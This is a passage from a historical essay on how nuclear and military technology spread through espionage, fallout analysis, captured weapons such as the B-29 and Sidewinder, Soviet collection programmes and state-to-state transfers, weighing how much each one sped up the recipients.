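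American physicists also had political reasons to rank the Sloika low. If the Soviet Union was ahead, Teller could say that Oppenheimer and others had wasted the American lead by opposing the hydrogen bomb. Bethe, who disagreed with Teller about this, sat on the panel that examined debris from the Soviet test and found no sign of a Teller–Ulam design. Carson Mark, another American weapons designer, had no objection to calling the Sloika a hydrogen bomb. But Bethe's verdict was not just partisanship, because the Soviet designers privately described the device much as he did.

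A military planner might have cared more that an aircraft could carry the Sloika, which weighed about 4.5 tons, while Mike weighed some 80 tons and was never meant to be a weapon. German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who later wrote the programme's history from closed archives, stresses this kind of milestone. In *The Race Accelerates*, he writes that the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs from aircraft in November 1955 and that the United States did not test one that way until 1956. That comparison overstates Soviet progress relative to the United States, which already had hydrogen bombs in its stockpile in 1954.

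The 37-month figure is better for tracing how the secret spread, because it compares the same achievement in both countries. Teller and Ulam wrote up their idea in March 1951, and the United States tested it twenty months later. Soviet scientists arrived at the idea in March or April 1954 and also needed about twenty months to test it. Nearly all of the lag was therefore the extra three years Soviet scientists took to find the idea. With the atomic bomb, by contrast, the hard part had been making the material.

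### What Fuchs passed on

Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb began because of espionage. Reports on American research reached Moscow in 1945, and newspapers added a little information. According to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*, The Times of London reported in October that year that the physicist Marcus Oliphant had said in a speech that vastly more powerful bombs were possible. Fuchs attended a secret conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos in April 1946, and in March 1948 he handed over detailed papers in London. The Soviet government responded by adding a second research group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov.

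Most of Fuchs's papers described an unworkable design that Teller had favoured since 1942. In 1950 Ulam and others calculated that it would need impractical amounts of a scarce material and would probably fizzle anyway. Bethe set this out in a secret memorandum of May 1952. Hirsch and Mathews (1990, *The H-Bomb*) got the government to declassify part of it. If the Russians had relied on Fuchs, Bethe wrote, "it must have led to the same failure". Teller replied that the new design was a fairly small step from the old ideas, and that Fuchs might have given away a principle it relied on.

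Russian archives later supported Teller's view of what Fuchs had disclosed and Bethe's view of what the Soviet Union got from it. Holloway concludes from Goncharov's work that Fuchs did pass on the principle, although Fuchs told the FBI that he had not. De Geer (2018) recalls in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the former Soviet intelligence chief Vladimir Barkovsky showed sketches of it at a 1996 conference in Dubna, Russia. But Soviet designers judged in 1950 that Fuchs's arrangement was more complicated than an alternative, and they kept it as a backup without analysing it. One of their two groups continued developing Teller's failed design until December 1953, three years after the Americans had lost faith in it.

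The Soviet designers were not unusually slow to see the significance of the information they had. Fuchs had worked out his arrangement with the mathematician John von Neumann, and it had been on file in the United States since May 1946. American physicists took nearly five years to find its real use, and by then they also had the results of their own calculations and a further idea from Ulam. There is strong evidence that Fuchs gave the Soviet Union this principle, but little evidence that it led Soviet designers to the two-stage bomb.

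Some information may also have passed from the Soviet programme to the American one. Arnold Kramish, who had provided American intelligence estimates on the Soviet programme, told De Geer that he had given Ulam a report on Soviet fusion experiments shortly before the breakthrough of 1951. Kramish believed that the report had inspired Ulam, but this is only his recollection, and it is no stronger as evidence than many of the stories about leaks to Moscow.

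### Reading the fallout

American scientists had learned much about the first Soviet atomic bomb from the dust that revealed the test. Hirsch and Mathews propose that the Soviet Union learned about Mike in the same way. They argue that competent physicists would have been able to infer from the debris what conditions the fusion fuel had been under, and that this would have pointed them to the right method. Bethe agreed when they interviewed him. He thought the three years between Mike and the Soviet bomb was about the time needed to study the debris and then design and build a weapon.

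Some American advisers had worried about this before the test. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, urged the State Department to postpone Mike, partly because he hoped for an agreement with Moscow not to test such bombs. Oppenheimer also expected the Soviets to learn a lot from the test. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later thought the Soviet bomb would very probably have come much later if the United States had not tested. If York is right, not testing might have prolonged the American lead more than secrecy did, but it would have left the United States with an untested design instead of a proven weapon.

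Hirsch and Mathews admitted that they did not know whether the Soviet Union had used the fallout. A top-secret Soviet report that has since come to light suggests that it did not. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955) describes the first comprehensive study that Kurchatov's laboratory in Moscow made of American debris, from March to June 1954. The study began sixteen months after the Mike test, from which Soviet scientists had detected only a faint trace in the spring of 1953.

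In the 1954 study, aircraft with filters flew back and forth across the western Soviet Union but detected nothing unusual before 20 March, because the first cloud had apparently passed to the south. A second team did better on flights between Beijing and Canton. After about 390,000 kilometres of flying, Kurchatov and colleagues concluded that the American bombs resembled the Soviet device of August 1953. In their report, dated February 1955, they still did not recognise that the Americans had a two-stage bomb, although Soviet designers had been working on their own for most of a year.

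Wellerstein and Geist found that Soviet weapons scientists remained unsure whether American bombs used the same principle as theirs, even after they had developed their own. This makes it less likely that someone else in the Soviet Union had interpreted the debris better. De Geer (1991) also argued on physical grounds, in *The radioactive signature of the hydrogen bomb*, that the evidence Hirsch and Mathews had in mind would not have revealed the idea without a further clue. The fallout theory was reasonable in 1990, but it now looks improbable for the Soviet Union.

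### The spring of 1954

Goncharov's explanation depends on the timing. In January 1954 Sakharov and Yakov Zel'dovich, who headed the other research group, outlined a two-stage bomb in a memorandum. They had the wrong mechanism for making the first stage act on the second, and colleagues doubted it would work. The experimental physicist Viktor Davidenko had been pressing them to think about two stages since 1952. Officials had just abandoned Teller's old design, and efforts to enlarge the Sloika were going badly.

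On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb in the Bravo shot. Goncharov argues that Soviet scientists then knew the Americans had a way to make very large bombs. The Soviet scientists had already proved the old design impossible, and nothing like the Sloika could reach that size, which left some form of two-stage bomb. They reviewed everything they knew and found the right mechanism by the end of April.

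In Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*, Gennady Gorelik, a historian of science and biographer of Sakharov, objects that there is no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project noticed how much larger Bravo was than the Sloika. The Soviet fallout report weakens this objection. To estimate how much radioactivity the aircraft would find, Davidenko assumed an American explosion of 17 megatons, more than forty times the size of the Sloika's. The report does not date his estimate but says the flights were partly based on it. Davidenko, who had been pressing for two stages, therefore seems to have known about the gap around the time of the breakthrough.

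Goncharov also thinks that somebody went back to Fuchs's 1948 papers. Gorelik believes instead that Sakharov, who had apparently never seen them, worked out the principle himself, and that Zel'dovich then recognised it as something he had read six years before and failed to appreciate. This would explain why Sakharov wrote that several people had the idea at once. But Goncharov records that Beria had the papers shown to Igor Tamm, the leader of Sakharov's group, in 1950.

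Others suspect a second spy. In *The Nuclear Express* (2009), the former American weapons designers Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman claimed that someone at Los Alamos gave Moscow the secret, without naming him. Historians thought the case sketchy but worth investigating, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Did a spy at Los Alamos give Soviets the H-bomb?* (2009). Lev Feoktistov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, also found it suspicious that the idea appeared so suddenly. He thought a few words from a well-placed source would have been enough for men as able as Sakharov and Zel'dovich.

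A hint of a few words would leave little trace, so nobody can rule one out. But Wellerstein and Geist make a good argument against it. Sakharov became the Soviet Union's most famous dissident, and the security services would have had strong reason to announce that his greatest invention was stolen, but they never did.

The surviving documents best fit, but do not prove, independent rediscovery helped by the demonstration effect and perhaps by a half-forgotten stolen paper. The work moved so fast that nobody wrote a report on the idea in the decisive weeks, and the first surviving account dates from August 1954. It credits the principles to a team effort by both groups and names Zel'dovich, Sakharov and their younger colleague Yurii Trutnev.

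American decisions influenced Soviet ones throughout. The Soviet leadership had recommendations for a hydrogen bomb programme by mid-1949 but made no decision until Truman announced his on 31 January 1950. Within four days a Soviet committee was discussing what to do, and a formal resolution followed on 26 February. Truman had told Moscow that Washington thought the bomb worth a major effort, though he had disclosed nothing about how to build it.

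### Britain in 1957

Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954. In January 1955 Prime Minister Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower that his experts were confident they had the secret. The first British tests, in May and June 1957, fell well short of the megaton the designers wanted. One device, Orange Herald, was very probably a large atomic bomb, as the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* argues, although the press took it for a hydrogen bomb. The first clear British success came on 8 November 1957, with a yield of about 1.8 megatons. The date of Britain's first hydrogen bomb, like that of the Soviet Union's, depends on which test counts, but for Britain the difference is only six months.

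Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists had informed him in 1960 that they got the idea from the debris of a Soviet test in November 1955. The United States used to give Britain samples of debris from Soviet tests to see what its scientists would conclude. If his account is right, Washington accidentally helped an ally obtain a secret that it was legally bound to withhold. The evidence is Bethe's memory of a conversation 29 years earlier. Churchill's letter also predates the Soviet test by ten months. His experts may have been overconfident, or had only part of the answer, in which case the debris could have supplied or confirmed the rest.

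### Why China overtook France

China tested a hydrogen bomb fourteen months before France, even though France had tested an atomic bomb more than four and a half years before China. Bethe called the Chinese success a puzzle to which he had no solution. Zhang (2024) notes in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* that China had already tested the principle at reduced power on 28 December 1966, two years and two months after its first atomic test, making it the fastest of the five countries by a wide margin.

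China's interval of under three years between its first atomic and hydrogen bomb tests was short mainly because the two programmes overlapped. Chinese physicists began theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb around the end of 1960, almost four years before the first atomic test, while another group was designing the atomic bomb. The work took nearly seven years and ended with an explosion of 3.3 megatons. The Soviet Union had taken a little over seven years, counting from the spring of 1948, when it assigned a second group to hydrogen bomb research.

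The Chinese physicists knew very little about how other countries had built the hydrogen bomb. According to Zhang, at one stage they were searching foreign newspapers for details. Soviet advisers, who left in 1960, had helped with the atomic bomb. The physicist Yu Min and his colleagues found a workable scheme in the autumn of 1965, after months of calculation on a computer in Shanghai. China also had a plant producing highly enriched uranium by 1964, whereas the French plant supplied none until 1967.

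France had capable physicists but little political pressure to build a hydrogen bomb. Its government and armed forces did not support research on one until 1966, according to Billaud and Journé (2008), in *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb*, a history based on Pierre Billaud's experience inside the programme. Their priority had been an atomic bomb that French aircraft could deliver. Then President de Gaulle, impatient that China might succeed first, demanded a hydrogen bomb by 1968. France tested one on 24 August that year, with a yield of 2.6 megatons, according to Atomic Archive's *Canopus*. Most of the eight and a half years between France's first atomic test and this one therefore passed before the state made a serious attempt.

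Billaud also reports that a tip from a foreign source hastened the French success. French accounts name the source as William Cook, scientific director of the British tests in 1957. He reportedly told a French military attaché in London in September 1967 which approach was correct. Britain was then trying to join the European Economic Community, over de Gaulle's opposition, so it had a motive to do France a favour. Whether Cook had his government's permission is unclear, and the story depends largely on French recollections.

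How much the tip mattered is also in dispute. The French physicist Michel Carayol had proposed the right idea in April 1967, five months before the tip, but his colleagues had not seen its importance among several competing schemes. On this account, Cook only told the French which of their own ideas to pursue. They tested it eleven months later. The Bravo test had similarly helped the Soviet Union by ruling out the alternatives.

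Knowing that a solution existed was not enough to find it. Soviet scientists took sixteen months after the Mike test to work out the method, and French scientists took more than fourteen years. Knowing it existed was most useful to people who were already working hard on the problem and had ruled out most of the wrong answers. For a country that had not begun, it mainly made the project seem worth starting.

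### A magazine works it out

In the late 1970s Howard Morland, an American freelance journalist without a security clearance, set out to discover how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb protected the weapons industry from public debate more than it protected the country. He read published material, toured weapons factories and questioned scientists and officials. *The Progressive*, a small monthly in Wisconsin, planned to publish the result, and early in 1979 a draft reached the Department of Energy.

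The government went to court to stop it. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The magazine replied that everything in the article came from public sources and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected it. Bethe gave evidence for the government, saying that the article went beyond the public literature.

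On 26 March 1979, federal judge Robert Warren barred publication of the article while the case continued. He accepted that it did not provide building instructions and that a country would still need large resources to make the weapon. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation build one faster, and he considered wrongly allowing publication worse than temporarily limiting the press.

The magazine appealed. Meanwhile Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, gave his own account of the idea in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ruled on whether the government could lawfully suppress information that a citizen had worked out for himself.

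By suing for an injunction, the government also revealed that Morland's article was at least close to right. Readers would otherwise have had no easy way to tell.

Morland's task was much easier than Sakharov's. By 1979 five countries had the weapon, and officials had been commenting on it for a quarter of a century. He also only had to explain the principle well enough for a magazine, not calculate whether a particular bomb would work or make any part of one. His success shows that by then secrecy could no longer keep the basic idea from a determined outsider. A country with his article would still have needed the special materials, a laboratory able to do the calculations, and an atomic bomb to set the weapon off.

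## Soviet copies of captured and interned Western weapons

Soviet aircraft and missile designers sometimes had an American weapon to take apart, while bomb designers had only reports and sketches. Two American weapons, the B-29 bomber and the Sidewinder missile, were copied and mass-produced this way. By the 1970s Moscow no longer relied on obtaining weapons by chance and had a state system for collecting Western technology on request.

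### The interned B-29s

The B-29 was the most advanced bomber of the Second World War. The programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air Force Magazine (2009). The aircraft first flew in September 1942 and entered combat on 5 June 1944. The Soviet Union asked for heavy bombers three times under Lend-Lease, and the United States refused each time.

On 29 July 1944, less than eight weeks after the B-29 first flew in combat, Captain Howard Jarrell landed one with electrical trouble at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. A second crashed in Soviet territory in August, and two more landed at Vladivostok in November. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke the Japanese, so it interned the aircraft and their crews. It later quietly let the crews leave through Iran but kept the bombers. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the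 U.S.S.R* recounts that Washington wanted good relations with Moscow and made no concerted effort to get the bombers back.

Soviet navy pilots tested one of the bombers in January 1945. Their superiors reported to Moscow that its pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns, radar and electronics were beyond what Soviet industry could make. On 22 June Stalin ordered an exact copy, which became the Tu-4. He put Andrei Tupolev in charge and cancelled the long-range bomber Tupolev was already designing. Stalin wanted no improvements, because a change to one part would force changes to others and delay the aircraft.

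Tupolev's engineers dismantled one B-29 in a hangar at Moscow's Central Airfield, removing the parts in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order. They measured, weighed and photographed each part and identified its materials. They kept a second B-29 on the ground as a reference and a third flying to train crews. A thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 drawings of some 105,000 parts, and more than 900 factories, institutes and other organisations worked on the copy.

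American measurements caused trouble throughout the copying of the B-29. The bomber's standard aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch thick, or 1.5875 millimetres, and Soviet mills could not roll sheet to that thickness. Using the next thickness up everywhere would have made the bomber too heavy, and using the next one down would have weakened it. The engineers calculated how much strength each piece needed and chose sheet between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres thick. The Tu-4 was only about 1 per cent heavier than the B-29.

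Tupolev made some substitutions, some of them with Stalin's approval. The Tu-4 had Soviet engines, which Soviet firms had developed from American designs they had built under licence. But according to FAS's *Tu-4 BULL*, these engines kept the B-29's turbocompressor and heat-resistant bearings. Soviet 23-millimetre cannon replaced the American machine guns. No Soviet factory could make tyres large enough for the bomber, so agents bought them abroad as war surplus.

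Yet the team copied a repair patch on the fuselage and the colour of the interior paint. Leonid Kerber, an engineer on the project, later explained that such details protected the team from Beria's police, who might have treated any visible difference as disobedience.

The first Tu-4 flew on 19 May 1947. Three appeared at an air show near Moscow that August, and Western observers assumed they were the interned bombers until a fourth aircraft, a passenger version, flew past. After trouble with propellers, landing gear and overheating engines, the Tu-4 became fully operational in 1948 and 1949. Soviet factories built 847 before production ended in 1952.

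The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew four years and eight months after the original and entered service four to five years after it. The time from the first capture to the Tu-4's entry into service was about the same, because the capture came so soon after the B-29's debut. The Tu-4 could have reached New York or Chicago only on a one-way mission. But a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb in a test in October 1951, so the copy gave the Soviet Union a way to deliver its new weapon.

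The aviation historian Walter Boyne, writing in Air Force Magazine, thinks that without the Tu-4 this would have taken many more years. The obvious alternative was Tupolev's cancelled bomber. Tupolev expected it to beat the B-29 in range and payload, but it was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. Soviet industry did not yet make such equipment to the B-29's standard, and the order to copy the B-29 forced it to learn how. The copy therefore probably saved more time on the equipment than on the airframe.

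The Soviet Union could copy the B-29 because it already had much of the necessary industry. It had led the world in building large bombers in the 1930s and had mass-produced smaller aircraft throughout the war. It also had a suitable engine. Soviet engineers even managed to copy the B-29's computerised gun-aiming system, which had seemed to Western observers to be beyond their reach. A country copying a weapon evidently needs a broad industrial base, but it can learn some of the hardest parts as it works.

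### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder is a small air-to-air missile that homes in on the heat of its target's engine. The US Navy introduced it in 1956, according to We Are The Mighty. In 1958 Chinese Nationalist pilots from Taiwan often could not get within gun range of the Communist MiG-17s they were fighting, which could fly higher and faster than their own aircraft. The United States rushed Sidewinders to the Nationalists, according to TWZ's *The Legendary Sidewinder Missile Made Its First Kill Over The Taiwan Strait*.

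On 28 September 1958 an American Sidewinder missile hit a MiG-17 and failed to explode. Chinese engineers found it stuck in the fuselage, took it apart and passed it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet copy, the K-13, entered service in 1960, according to the EurAsian Times.

| Copy | Original enters service | First sample obtained | Copy enters service | Lag behind the original | Time from capture |
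|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 | June 1944 | July 1944 | 1948–49 | 4 to 5 years | 4 to 5 years |
| K-13 | 1956 | September 1958 | 1960 | About 4 years | About 2 years |

The missile was much smaller and simpler than the bomber and took about half as long to copy. Soviet engineers also learned from its simplicity. According to Amusing Planet's *How The Soviets Stole And Copied The American Sidewinder Missile* (2024), Soviet missiles of the time were more complicated. The Sidewinder came in modules that were easy to produce and handle, its homing head was much smaller than Soviet ones, and it had better steering and stability. Gennadiy Sokolovskiy, an engineer at the Vympel design bureau, called it "a university offering a course in missile construction technology" and said it had changed how his colleagues approached later missiles.

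Vympel's engineers could learn from the Sidewinder because they already designed missiles and Soviet industry already made homing heads, though these were larger than the Sidewinder's. China obtained the missile first, but it had barely begun to build a missile industry.

The Soviet Union obtained the B-29 bomber and the Sidewinder missile because they were used in combat. American crews were flying the B-29 against Japan, and Taiwan's pilots fired Sidewinders supplied by the United States. The United States could have protected the B-29 by keeping it away from Japan, but then it would have had little reason to build the bomber. In 1999, the United States lost an F-117 in combat.

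### Collecting to order

Much of what outsiders know about the later Soviet system for collecting foreign technology comes from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel and trained engineer who evaluated stolen technology. In 1981 he began supplying documents to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about him that July. Gus Weiss, who read the documents at the time as a member of Reagan's National Security Council staff, counts 4,000 of them in *Duping the Soviets*. He writes that they named more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB branch that collected technology abroad.

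The US government made much of this public in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Office of the Secretary of Defense issued the report, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, wrote in a covering letter to one copy, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, that the recipient might find the report's style familiar.

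The process began when engineers in twelve defence industries asked for particular machines or documents. The Military Industrial Commission, or VPK, compiled the requests into lists, set a maximum price for each item and assigned it to one or more collectors. The collectors included the KGB, the GRU, the East European intelligence services, the foreign trade ministry and the Academy of Sciences. Each year the industries reported what they had received and how much it had saved them.

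From 1976 to 1980, Soviet collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and over 400,000 documents, which fully met more than 3,500 requests. About 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified. Many came from public databases, scientific conferences and NASA.

The success rate is uncertain. According to the Pentagon report, the collectors fully or partly met about a third of the requests each year. Weiss puts Line X's success rate at two-thirds to three-quarters. The figures may differ because unmet requests stayed on the list from year to year, or because Weiss counts only the KGB's share.

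Soviet industries credited the programme with saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs over the five years. But the VPK set aside about half a billion roubles a year to buy equipment and documents, or some 2.5 billion in total. If it spent most of that, the programme cost more than it saved in research. The savings figure excludes capital costs and the value of better weapons, so the programme may still have been worthwhile. A US National Academies panel warned in *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that the people who wrote the Soviet papers may have exaggerated their successes to please their superiors.

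The best result the Pentagon described came from documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet engineers estimated that these documents saved them five years and the equivalent of $55 million in developing radars for their own fighters. Western material generally shortened research by up to two years for projects at an advanced stage and up to five years for those at an early stage. Yet the Office of the Secretary of Defense found that the Soviet Union was still taking about as long as before to field a new weapon. Its designers seem to have used the time they saved to make weapons more sophisticated.

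The Soviet Union ran a second programme to acquire factory equipment in bulk, often through front companies that hid the real buyer to evade Western export controls. Richard Mueller, a West German trader, ran more than 75 such firms. In 1983 he tried to ship seven large American computers to the Soviet Union, but Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the consignment. Over about a decade, the programme brought in more than 2,500 major pieces of chipmaking equipment.

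Western governments used Vetrov's information to disrupt Soviet collection. Weiss says that they expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources, and that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. He also says the CIA took up his suggestion to feed Soviet collectors altered products, including computer chips and gas pipeline turbines, that would pass inspection and fail later. Weiss was proud of the scheme and says the Soviets never detected it, which makes its effects hard to check. If he is right, copying also exposed the Soviets to sabotage by a rival who knew what was on the list.

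### The copied IBM computers

In the mid-1970s the VPK asked the KGB for documents on three models of the IBM 370, a large American business computer, and for information about IBM's new projects. The Soviet bloc was already building its own series, Ryad, on the architecture of the 370 and its predecessor, the 360. A computer's architecture includes the instructions it can carry out, so a machine with IBM's architecture could run programs written for IBM computers. IBM delivered its first 360s in 1965, and the first Ryad machines appeared six or seven years later, in the early 1970s.

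Soviet engineers also copied components. Their KR580IK80A microprocessor was a modified Intel 8080A and kept most of the American part number. The Pentagon expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together, and then master the manufacturing process.

Engineers can reproduce an instruction set from manuals, but some hardware was much harder to match. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* identified supercomputers and fast magnetic disks as the worst Soviet weaknesses. It predicted no Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after an American company delivered its first.

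### Did copying keep the Soviet Union behind?

Copying can begin only after someone else has finished the original, and critics concluded that the Soviet Union's reliance on it kept the country permanently behind. The National Academies panel came close to this view. It estimated that the Soviet Union was roughly five to ten years behind the West in most technologies with both civilian and military uses, and saw no sign of the gap closing. It thought that dependence on mostly outdated Western equipment might have maintained or even widened the gap, especially in computing.

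A delay in copying matters much more in a field that changes quickly. Armed forces still use versions of the Sidewinder, so getting a copy four years late did the Soviet Union little harm. A computer six years behind IBM's was already out of date, and by the time Soviet engineers had mastered the 360, IBM was selling the 370. The request for news of IBM's future projects suggests that Soviet planners expected to keep following IBM.

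Tanks are the best evidence against the critics. The Soviet industry that made armour and optical equipment reported the largest savings from Western technology, but the Pentagon judged Soviet tank technology equal to or slightly better than the West's, and thought the industry was using Western material to strengthen its existing position. Copying the B-29 as the Tu-4 did not leave Tupolev dependent on Boeing either. His own jet bomber, the Tu-16, began replacing the Tu-4 in 1954, and he built it with an industry that work on the Tu-4 had helped to modernise.

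Maynard Anderson, a Pentagon security official, believed that Line X had halved the expected American lead in new weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997). The article also says that some Soviet copies, such as the Kirov-class cruiser, entered service before the American systems they imitated, but it doesn't name those systems, so the claim is hard to check.

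Estimates of the Soviet lag in chip-making conflict. The Pentagon reported that the Western lead had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years by 1985. But Weiss cites Roald Sagdeev, a science adviser to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviet Union had trailed by 15 years in computers and microelectronics. The Pentagon was arguing for tighter export controls, so it had a reason to emphasise how much the thefts had achieved. Sagdeev knew Soviet science from the inside, so his figure deserves at least as much weight.

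Copying may also have been more a result of Soviet backwardness than a cause of it, because Soviet industry had problems that would have remained even if the KGB had stolen nothing. Hanson, in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, explains that Soviet factory managers preferred Western machines because domestic suppliers delivered late, neglected quality and offered no repairs or spare parts. The Pentagon likewise blamed the country's failure to innovate on poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation.

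"Permanently behind" is therefore too strong as a general verdict, though it fits computing fairly well. The Soviet Union had capable computers of its own design in the 1960s, such as the BESM-6, but the decision to follow IBM drew money and engineers away from that work. Soviet designers might have done better by continuing it, but they would have had to write their own software and rely on the same factories.

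## Governments that handed the technology over

Governments have handed over guarded technologies for reasons including trade, wartime need and a shared enemy. The Soviet Union, for example, bought its best early jet engine from Rolls-Royce with the British government's permission. By contrast, it could copy the American B-29 because a few of the bombers happened to land on its territory. The table lists six transfers and how long each recipient took to produce something with what it received.

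| What changed hands | From and to | When | What the recipient then produced | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity magnetron, for radar | Britain to United States | September 1940 | First 30 American copies | Weeks |
| Nene jet engine | Britain to Soviet Union | 1947 | Copies in the first MiG-15 fighters | About 18 months |
| Bomb-making plants, training and missiles | Soviet Union to China | 1957–60 | First atomic test, October 1964 | 7 years |
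| Nuclear warhead designs | United States to Britain | From 1958 | British-built version of an American warhead | About 3 years |
| Reactor, plutonium plant and bomb design | France to Israel | About 1959–65 | First weapon, probably by 1967 | About 8 years |
| Enriched uranium, enrichment technology and bomb design | China to Pakistan | 1981–86 | First weapon, probably in 1990 | About 9 years |

### The magnetron

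Britain's Chain Home radar stations used wavelengths of more than 10 metres. For aircraft and ships, scientists wanted about 10 centimetres, which would allow small antennas, sharper images and a beam narrow enough to avoid echoes from the ground. But no vacuum tube they had could produce enough power at that wavelength. In November 1939 two physicists at Birmingham University, John Randall and Henry Boot, designed a suitable tube in an afternoon. In their device, the cavity magnetron, a magnet made electrons circle past hollows in a copper block, generating strong radio waves. The first one worked on 21 February 1940 and produced 400 watts at 9.8 centimetres.

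Others had the idea for the cavity magnetron before Randall and Boot. Redhead (2001), in *The Invention of the Cavity Magnetron and Its Introduction into Canada*, describes an American patent of 1934, a Soviet tube of 1936–37 that produced 300 watts, and a Japanese one that produced 500 watts by 1939. Randall and Boot almost certainly knew of none of them. Their version was easier to cool and fitted between the poles of a smaller magnet, so engineers could run it at much higher power. It also benefited from a tube with a better electron source, which the French engineer Maurice Ponte brought as a gift to the General Electric Company's laboratory in London on 8 May 1940. By August the company had a magnetron that produced about 10 kilowatts in short pulses.

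Sir Henry Tizard, the Air Ministry's chief scientific adviser, suggested early in 1940 that Britain share its military secrets with the United States and Canada in exchange for help with technology and production. Officials argued over the idea for months, and Churchill gave final approval only on 9 August. The magnetron crossed the Atlantic by liner in a black metal deed box, along with blueprints, manuals and films. James Phinney Baxter, the official American historian of wartime science, called it "the most valuable cargo ever brought to our shores".

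Bell Labs received the tube within weeks and made the first 30 American copies, according to Hackaday's *Hacking When It Counts* (2018), which puts eventual American production at a million. The mission also led directly to the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT News' *How Tizard Mission Paved Way for MIT Research*. Scientists there built magnetrons into more than 100 radar systems. Brittain (1985) puts American wartime spending on radar at over two billion dollars. British industry could not have matched this. Its two main magnetron manufacturers had made 2,000 of the tubes by the end of 1941.

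Germany had done no work on cavity magnetrons and was astonished to find one in a British bomber that crashed in 1943, three years after Randall and Boot built their first tube. The device had stayed secret while it was shipped to America and mass-produced there, but Britain exposed it by flying it over enemy territory. The United States later lost the secret of its Sidewinder missile in a similar way, by letting an ally fire it.

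### Britain after the McMahon Act

The United States shared some of its nuclear technology with Britain during the war, then abruptly stopped. Under an agreement that Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in August 1943, about twenty British scientists went to Los Alamos. In September 1944 the two leaders agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat. Congress knew nothing of these agreements when it debated the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. The exposure of the British spy Alan Nunn May early in 1946 strengthened those who wanted strict secrecy. From 1 August 1946 the Act barred American officials from sharing information about atomic weapons with any other country.

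A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952 in the hull of a frigate off north-western Australia, seven years and two months after the first American test.

The Act works as a natural experiment because it cut off a partner with trained people on a known date. Britain took five years and nine months from its decision to build a bomb to its first test. The Soviet Union took four years from Stalin's decree, with stolen papers but nobody who had worked at Los Alamos. France had neither stolen papers nor Los Alamos staff and took between five and six years, although it already had a civilian nuclear programme when it committed itself in 1954. Britain's trained people therefore did not make it noticeably faster than its rivals.

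British scientists had helped to design the American plutonium bomb, but Groves had kept them away from the reactors at Hanford that made the plutonium. This is probably the main reason Britain's own plutonium was not ready until 1952. Britain had to design its own reactors, at Windscale in north-west England, and the first started in October 1950. The McMahon Act therefore hindered Britain mainly by withholding knowledge of industrial plant. It came too late to protect the bomb's design, which the British could largely reconstruct from memory.

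Halting the exchange with Britain did not protect the American monopoly either, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years before Britain did. Fuchs was by then head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and was helping Penney. His arrest in 1950 ended talks about resuming the exchange.

Congress relented in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the Sputnik satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. The amended law allowed the United States to share weapon designs only with an ally that had made substantial progress on its own, which in practice meant Britain. The two governments signed an agreement that July. Britain soon replaced its own hydrogen bomb design with a version of an American warhead, which entered service in 1961.

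### Rolls-Royce engines for the Soviet Union

Clement Attlee's government wanted trade with Moscow, and it gave Rolls-Royce permission to sell the Soviet Union ten Nene jet engines in September 1946 and another fifteen in March 1947. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, gave Parliament these figures in November 1948 and said that the Soviet Union had received 55 British jet engines of all types in 1947 (Hansard, 1948). Flight International later reported 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents, a smaller Rolls-Royce engine. Subtracting the 25 Nenes from Strauss's total leaves 30 engines, which matches the Derwent figure, so the two accounts seem to disagree only about ten Nenes.

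When an MP complained that the sale had saved the Soviet Union years of research, Strauss replied that none of the engines was on the secret list. Strictly speaking, Britain sold the Nene before it had begun to guard it. Its policy changed soon afterwards, and in February 1949 Strauss said that the government did not intend to sell the Soviet Union any type of jet engine (Hansard, 1949). The Americans were furious, and told the British ambassador that selling such engines was unwise and unnecessary.

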